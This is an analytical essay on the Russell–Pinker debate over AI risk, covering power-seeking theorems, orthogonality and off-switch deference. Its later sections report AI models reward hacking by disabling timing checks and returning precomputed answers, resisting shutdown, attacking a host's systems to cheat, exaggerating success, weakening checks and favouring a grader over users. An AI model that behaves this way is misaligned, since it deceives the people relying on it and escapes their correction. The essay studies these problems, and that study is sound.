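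The example should also worry anyone who threatens what the bee protects, since the bee dies attacking them. Software might give itself up even more readily, because it can leave copies behind. Bostrom thinks that for such a system, keeping its goals may matter more than keeping any particular body or program. An AI that lets people delete one copy while others carry on with the task has not accepted human control.

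Russell said he knew of no serious thinkers on existential risk who believed that a will to dominance was the problem, and he called the idea a straw man. He cited instead Omohundro's argument that a powerful optimiser with any finite list of goals will try to get more computing power and other resources. This is a fair account of Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Russell did not discuss the phone or the bee. When Pinker spoke next, he did not defend the charge and moved on to engineering and testing.

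Still, people who write about the danger have contributed to the misunderstanding. In the first chapter of his book, Russell compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of a superior alien civilisation, and includes an imaginary email in which the aliens announce that they will be here in thirty to fifty years. A reader might understandably come away from this comparison imagining superintelligent machines as conquerors.

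### What mathematicians have proved

Since 2015 several researchers have tried to state the argument mathematically. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. The philosopher David Thorstad examines it closely in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Roughly, a state gives the agent more power if it could do well from there under many different rewards. They then shuffle the rewards among the states and ask how often the best course of action keeps the agent's options open.

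In a simple example of this result, a patient machine will end up in one of four states and stay there permanently. One state is "off", and if the machine stays on, it can choose any of the other three. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in only 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With more states to choose from, the share would be higher still, because shutting down would rule out more alternatives.

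So most goals, in a precise sense, favour staying on. But the theorem counts possible goals and assumes that the agent pursues them optimally, and people don't choose goals for their machines by shuffling rewards. Thorstad calls this problem "designer neutrality", and he says we can learn at most from such results that designers need to use some judgement.

This is less damaging to Russell than it sounds, because he wrote his book to persuade designers to use a different kind of judgement. He needs the theorem only to show that they will not get an obedient machine by default. Pinker assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build in the wish for power, so his argument requires machines to be obedient by default.

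An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent will strip a region it is indifferent to whenever this helps it elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that an agent will exploit a region it cares about if it gains enough elsewhere by doing so. For example, if the difference between the best and worst that could happen in the region is worth 5 to the agent, it will still exploit the region for a gain of 8 elsewhere. An agent's caring a little about people would therefore not protect them if it had enough to gain by exploiting them.

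Thorstad objects that the weight given to the region where people live is a number in the model, which designers could make large so that resources would flow towards us. He is right about the model. In practice, though, designers would also have to specify what counts as a good outcome for the region, and Russell's complaint is that nobody knows how to do that.

Thorstad's strongest objection is that even if power is useful for many goals, an agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks a machine might have similar scruples, or simple substitutes for them. For example, designers could tell it to ignore any action that people would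 be too likely to judge catastrophic.

He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on what follows if we assume very little about the designers. He says Gallow's results suggest that agents would then tend to pursue only a few things, which don't include world domination: keeping their options open, keeping their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

That short list is enough to answer the question Pinker asked in 2015. A machine that tends to keep its options open and to protect its current goals has a reason to disable a safeguard that threatens either. But Russell also mentions "taking over the world" as an extreme case of the same tendency, and the theorems don't show that a machine would go that far. To show that, he has to argue that the machine would lack anything like Thorstad's scruples, and he bases that argument on the difficulty of writing down human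 values, not on instrumental convergence.

Although Häggström was impatient in Brussels, he is also cautious about the theory. Two years later, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he tested it against four objections, including the messiness of human motives. He found them far from conclusive, but he advised some humility about the theory's predictions and said it needed more rigorous foundations.

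Turner has come to doubt a different idea, that reward functions specify a machine's goals. He had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, and in a review of *Human Compatible* on his website, TurnTrout, he praised its explanation of instrumental subgoals. The review had assumed that reward functions specify goals, which he now calls a misconception in a note added at the top. In his view, a reward in training mostly controls how strongly each example changes the system. It shapes the system, but the system need not end up pursuing the reward.

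If Turner is right, Russell's phrase "any objective we do build in" does not describe modern AI very well, because engineers train a model and then have to find out what, if anything, it pursues. The coffee calculation is then hard to apply, since nobody can say for certain what is worth 1 to the machine. This does little to support Pinker, because engineers who don't know which goals they have put in can't be sure they have left out the dangerous ones. In experiments since 2025, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though it is still unclear how far Russell's reason explains this.

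## Would a more intelligent machine have better goals?

Some people who don't worry about superintelligence expect it to work out the right goals for itself. Russell discusses this view on pages 166–168 without naming anyone who holds it. He says its proponents often appeal to the theory that more intelligent people have more altruistic and lofty aims, and adds that this theory may partly reflect how the proponents see themselves.

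Russell begins with Hume's argument that we cannot deduce what we ought to do from facts about the natural world. He illustrates this with a chess set. Someone could study the board and pieces forever without finding the goal of checkmate there, because people can use the same set for suicide chess or for games that nobody has invented yet. A machine that studies the world will learn a great deal about what people want, but those facts alone will not make it want the same things.

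Bostrom makes the same point about artificial minds in his orthogonality thesis. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will take its passengers to any address they choose. If engineers make it a better driver, it won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by seventeen.

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. It therefore implies that intelligence does not guarantee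 good behaviour, but it does not show that bad behaviour is likely.

Russell adds that it is hard to see why a rational agent would abandon its objective for a "right" one, and that iron-eating bacteria would also have to agree on which objective is right. The remark about bacteria is weak, because someone who believes in moral truths need not think that bacteria have to accept them, any more than they have to accept arithmetic.

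Pinker accepts the thesis, so none of this is aimed at him. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he called it a "fancy-schmancy way" of referring to Hume's distinction. But he also said that it doesn't take much to get from reasoning to morality. He argued that once we want to persuade other people, or depend on how they treat us, we have to grant them what we demand for ourselves, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you".

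This explains well why creatures who need one another arrive at something like the Golden Rule, but it is less reassuring about a machine that could get what it wanted without persuading anyone. Even a machine that did need to persuade people could offer them impartial arguments only for as long as these were useful.

### The "self-refuting" stories

Pinker's own objection is that an intelligent machine would understand what its instructions meant. In his *Possible Minds* essay, he lists some of the disasters that people imagine. A machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, told to maximise happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because it learned about happiness from pictures of smiles. Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful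 machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and he says the same about the ability to interpret what a speaker means in context.

Russell quotes this on page 168 and replies that the goals given to the machine leave out some of what people care about, and that nothing in the standard model makes it take the missing goals into account. He does not see conflicting goals as the problem, because the standard model has handled them since the early days of decision theory.

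Russell's reply deals with conflicting goals, but he says nothing separately about interpreting intentions, which is Pinker's better point. A machine that can work out what people meant can also work out much of what they forgot to mention, so it may know about far more than the goals it was given. Russell's answer therefore has to depend on whether the machine would "care" about what people want. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature intended by a rule and still look for a way around it, and understanding the rule better will probably help. Pinker himself separates goals from intelligence, and on that view the skill of interpreting an intention is separate from the goal of acting on it.

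Pinker could answer that people will give machines orders in ordinary language, so a machine would have to interpret an order before it had a goal. This is true of a machine that already has the goal of doing what people mean. Engineers would still have to give it that goal, because a machine could understand what people mean without aiming to do it.

Russell uses the same distinction, rather carelessly, against the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had written that a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals set by people "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. Russell replies that such a program is possible and even inevitable. He argues that if the best plan for reaching the goals causes problems for people, the goals must have omitted something people value, and the machine will carry out the plan anyway. But he adds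 that the machine "may well be aware" of the problems, which is what Brooks had said. Their real disagreement is about whether that awareness would stop the machine. In an endnote, Russell describes Brooks as arguing that an intelligent machine "cannot help but pursue human objectives", which goes well beyond the sentence Russell quotes.

Two reviewers of the book made complaints like Pinker's in October 2019. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled to identify any intelligence in the machine that, in Russell's story, asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. In *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would temper what an intelligent machine did. Mitchell goes further than Pinker because she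 makes values part of intelligence, which brings her close to the view that Russell had described without attributing it to anyone.

Leslie's complaint is partly about the meaning of "intelligent". When Pinker made a similar point in 2020, Russell suggested that they stop using the word, since Pinker seemed to mean by it that a machine always behaves as we would wish. The ocean machine would still use up our air even if we didn't call it intelligent.

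### One goal or a thousand

Pinker also argued in the Future of Life Institute debate that the scare stories all involve a single goal, although even stupid artefacts serve several. Car designers want a car to go from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He called a super-optimiser with only one goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

Russell called this distinction "a complete red herring". A machine with many goals has to weigh them against one another, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. What matters is whether people would rank those futures the same way. Designers might list a thousand things that people value and leave out a million more that never occurred to them. Russell said nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, because nobody is discussing whether to make it orange with pink stripes, but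 a lot of people would be upset if it happened. He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme value, because this helps it do better on the things that are listed.

For example, suppose someone has nine units of a resource to divide among three goods, and the true worth of the result is the product of the three amounts. An even split gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Now suppose a machine's objective includes only the first two goods, and it maximises their product. The even split scores 3 × 3 = 9, but the machine can score 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 by moving the third good's units to the other two. The true worth is then 4.5 × 4.5 × 0 = 0, even though the machine balances its two goals perfectly.

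A weaker machine would do less harm. If it could take only one unit from the third good, it would choose 3.5, 3.5 and 2. Its score would rise from 9 to 12.25, but the true worth would fall from 27 to 24.5. Its owners might well be pleased and give it more power.

The disaster depends on multiplying the amounts, however, which makes each good indispensable, as air and water are. Suppose instead that the true worth is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The even split is then worth 3 × √3, or about 5.20, and the machine's choice is worth 2 × √4.5, or about 4.24, a loss of about 18 per cent. How much harm an omission does therefore depends on what people left out and whether more of something else can make up for it.

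Russell is right that the number of goals does not settle the question, but Pinker's point has some value because a longer list is more likely to include the indispensable things. Russell conceded that adding goals reduces the risk, but he invited Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper so that others could look for ways it would fail. Pinker answered that engineers should build tools for specific problems and not empower a general optimiser at all.

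The car is an awkward example for Pinker because clean air was missing from its design goals for more than half a century. Manufacturers widely fitted catalytic converters only in the 1970s, under pressure from new limits on exhaust fumes. But people survived the omission and eventually corrected it, as Pinker would expect.

### The clue Russell takes from his critics

Russell ends his reply by saying that Brooks and Pinker offer "some useful clues". He agrees that it seems stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect and ignore how unhappy people are about it. He thinks it seems stupid to us because we care about other people's preferences and know that we don't know all of them. He wants to build both traits into machines, so that their only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn from how people behave.

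Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Say it is considering an action that has a 0.6 chance of being worth +1 to its owner and a 0.4 chance of being worth −1. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and if it does nothing, the value is 0. But it can leave the decision to the owner, who will allow a good action and switch the machine off before a bad one. The expected value is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The machine would therefore lose 0.4 by disabling its off switch and acting, whereas a machine that fetches coffee for a fixed reward can gain by disabling its switch.

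Real owners make mistakes. If the owner judges both good and bad actions correctly with probability *q*, then deferring is worth 0.6*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.4. This is better than acting alone only if *q* is above 0.6. When the stakes are equal, as here, the machine gains by deferring only if *q* is higher than the probability it assigns to its plan being good. A machine that is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good will overrule an owner who is right 90 per cent of the time. It may be right to do so, but the arrangement gives no protection against a machine that is confident and wrong.

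The reviewer at Slate Star Codex describes one way this could happen. A robot has excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them that much only on weekends, and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth. If it considers every possibility, it will learn only what she wants at one minute of one day in one room. Russell admits in the book that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this kind of problem. In the 2020 debate, he raised the further difficulty that a machine might change people's preferences, and nobody knows which changes would be reasonable.

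### What language models understand and what they do

In 2020, both men thought machines understood language poorly. Pinker complained that asking for digital music players without a camera got you a list of music players with discussions of their cameras. Language models now handle such requests easily, and far vaguer ones too. Machines have become much better at working out what people mean as they have become more capable, which supports what Pinker wrote in 2019. There is little reason now to worry that an advanced model might not realise that people who want a cure for cancer do not want tumours.

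Models do not always act on what they understand. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got high scores by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code. It returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and disabled the measurement of its running time. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

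In another task, METR ran o3 twenty times with each of several instructions and counted how often it planned to cheat. It did so in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, and just as often when they included a request not to cheat. The figure was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 per cent when the instructions presented the work as part of Alzheimer's research. With only twenty runs each, the differences between these figures mean little, but the requests clearly did not solve the problem. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

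Older examples fit Pinker's diagnosis better. An AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was subverting a race. Misunderstanding is not enough to explain o3's behavior. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

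o3's cheating may be less significant than it first appears. It cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs across METR's larger set of tasks, and on some tasks it reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted. It may also have treated the tests as games in which clever tricks were welcome. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, partly because the model openly described what it was doing.

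The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) surveys it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI and is not neutral. In the most relevant experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to believe various things about the preferences of users, developers and the grading program. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and did so more strongly the further its original training had progressed. This is close to a direct test of Russell's claim, since the model had information about what people wanted and gave more weight to the score.

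Rogero also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. The research group Transluce found such behaviour outside tests too. In records of real coding work, models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on what they did, and nearly 2 per cent of the records contained severe cases.

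If intelligence improved a machine's goals, we might expect more capable models to cheat less. SpecBench, a benchmark that Rogero cites, found that they do. Another, ImpossibleBench, found the opposite for most models, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. Both results are consistent with Bostrom's view, since he claims only that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals. But together they make it hard to argue that goals reliably improve with intelligence.

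### Do written values change the design?

In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell predicted that the standard model would become "progressively untenable". Developers have moved away from it in some respects. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written and so picks up much of their common sense, as Mitchell's argument would suggest, and nobody gives the finished model a formula to maximise.

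In the later stages of training, developers score the model's answers and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes flattery, padding and invented reasoning to training models on simplified scores for complex human goals. Rogero describes a similar case. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the scoring model it built turned out to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned them too often. Such scores are fixed objectives that leave things out, even if the trained model does not pursue the score itself.

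Anthropic has tried to put more of what people care about into words. *Claude's new constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, explains why Claude models should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model has to interpret such a document in context, which is the ability Pinker had in mind. The approach also resembles Russell's proposal, because Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight.

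Russell's machine defers because it is unsure what people want and expects them to know better, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to defer because Claude's values may have turned out wrong in training. Anthropic's approach covers the case of a machine that is confident but mistaken, which Russell's calculation does not, but only if training has made the model care about oversight.

Written values have not stopped AI models from cheating. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. Rogero reports that, by the auditor's count, the model had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of its successes. Looking up a solution may simply save a programmer time at work, but it defeats the purpose of a test.

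Developers still rely on scored tasks to teach models many skills, and Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that rewards models can game may reinforce misaligned behaviour. In 2025, METR thought that more training in following people's intentions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop models from exploiting automatic scores. But someone or something has to judge whether a model has followed those intentions, and METR warned that the model could learn to convince the judge instead of following them.
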